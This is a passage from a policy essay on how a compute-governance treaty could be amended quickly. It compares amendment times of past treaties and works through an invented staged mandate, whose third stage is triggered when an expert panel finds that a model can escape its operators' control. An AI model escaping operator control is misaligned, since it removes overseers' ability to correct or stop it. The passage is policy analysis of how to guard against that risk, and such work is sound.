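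The first two changes were faster partly because they did not need new ratifications. The health amendments bound every member that did not reject them in time, so the United States had to formally reject them. The IMF's reform needed approval from members with 85% of the votes, and the United States, with more than 15%, held it up until Congress approved. An amendment to widen the convention on protecting nuclear material took even longer, almost eleven years, to enter into force. A plan to enlarge the IAEA's Board, which its members adopted in 1999, was still not in force 25 years later.

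These times leave out the negotiations beforehand. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, for example, came six years after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme. METR's estimate for Anthropic's models also suggests that AI progress is speeding up. Training efficiency may not keep improving at a constant rate for five years, but even the slower rate in the table would make a threshold badly outdated before an ordinary amendment took effect. A compute treaty should therefore let members change technical numbers without ratification, within limits set in advance.

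### A staged mandate worked through

Giving the body a new power is a bigger change than revising a number in its mandate. The founders could avoid a second ratification by agreeing at the start on powers that remain unavailable until a defined event occurs. Such a staged mandate would spell out the later powers. The proposed compute consortium might also grow later, but its design leaves those powers vague. The table shows an invented example with 30 members, in which 20 votes make a two-thirds majority.

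| Stage | Powers | Trigger | Vote | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep a register, collect cloud companies' reports and count chips on site | The treaty takes effect | None | None |
| 2 | Use network taps to check what large clusters compute | Proof of an undeclared run above 10^26 FLOP, or refusal to admit inspectors for 14 days | Starts after 60 days unless 20 members object | Three years, unless 20 members renew it |
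| 3 | Order a government to suspend a training run | An expert panel finds in its quarterly tests that a model can escape its operators' control | 20 members must approve within seven days | 30 days for each order; two years for the power, unless 20 members renew it |

The treaty would bar the body from using armed force or regulating opinions at every stage, and only a unanimous amendment could change that. In Stage 3 the body would gain some control over private compute, but it would act through governments and could not switch off a chip itself.

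If a government refuses to let inspectors visit a suspicious site, the refusal triggers stage 2 after 14 days. Without this rule, a government could block stage 2 by hiding the evidence that would trigger it. The body can use its taps 60 days after stage 2 is triggered unless 20 members have objected. Over the roughly ten weeks this takes, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by about a fifth if it were falling to a third each year.

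Stage 3 would probably face the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. The United States and China would be reluctant to let 20 other governments stop their companies. But if each had a veto, the body could not act against the countries with the most compute. One compromise would let the first order stand for 30 days but allow the affected government to veto its renewal. A mistaken order could then cost a data centre up to a month's sales, which is serious but limited, and the pause would give other governments time to respond. Either country might still reject the compromise.

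The panel could also raise false alarms. If it had a 5% chance of wrongly finding such a model in each quarterly test, it would have a 64% chance of doing so at least once in five years (1 − 0.95^20). Requiring two findings in a row would cut this to about 4%, if the errors were independent. But a panel that recognised a truly dangerous model 80% of the time would do so twice in a row only 64% of the time, and the second finding would come three months after the first. The vote in stage 3 protects better against false alarms, provided that members can see the evidence and do not simply vote with their allies.

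A government might also hide an accident if admitting it could trigger stronger powers. The treaty could make this less likely by exempting promptly reported incidents from the trigger, while still letting the panel test the model involved.

Renewal would cause trouble even after three years without a violation. Eleven members might decide that the network taps were unnecessary and let stage 2 lapse, although the taps might be the reason nobody had cheated. Shorter renewal periods would give members more chances to remove a power they disliked, but would also create more opportunities for deadlock.

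Finally, the body would need the means to use its legal powers. Network taps may take up to five years to develop, so the body could not wait for a violation before preparing them. It would have to develop them during stage 1, and members would have to install them in large data centres and leave them inactive. Governments that fear the body's growth would then have to accept its equipment years before they had agreed that it was needed.
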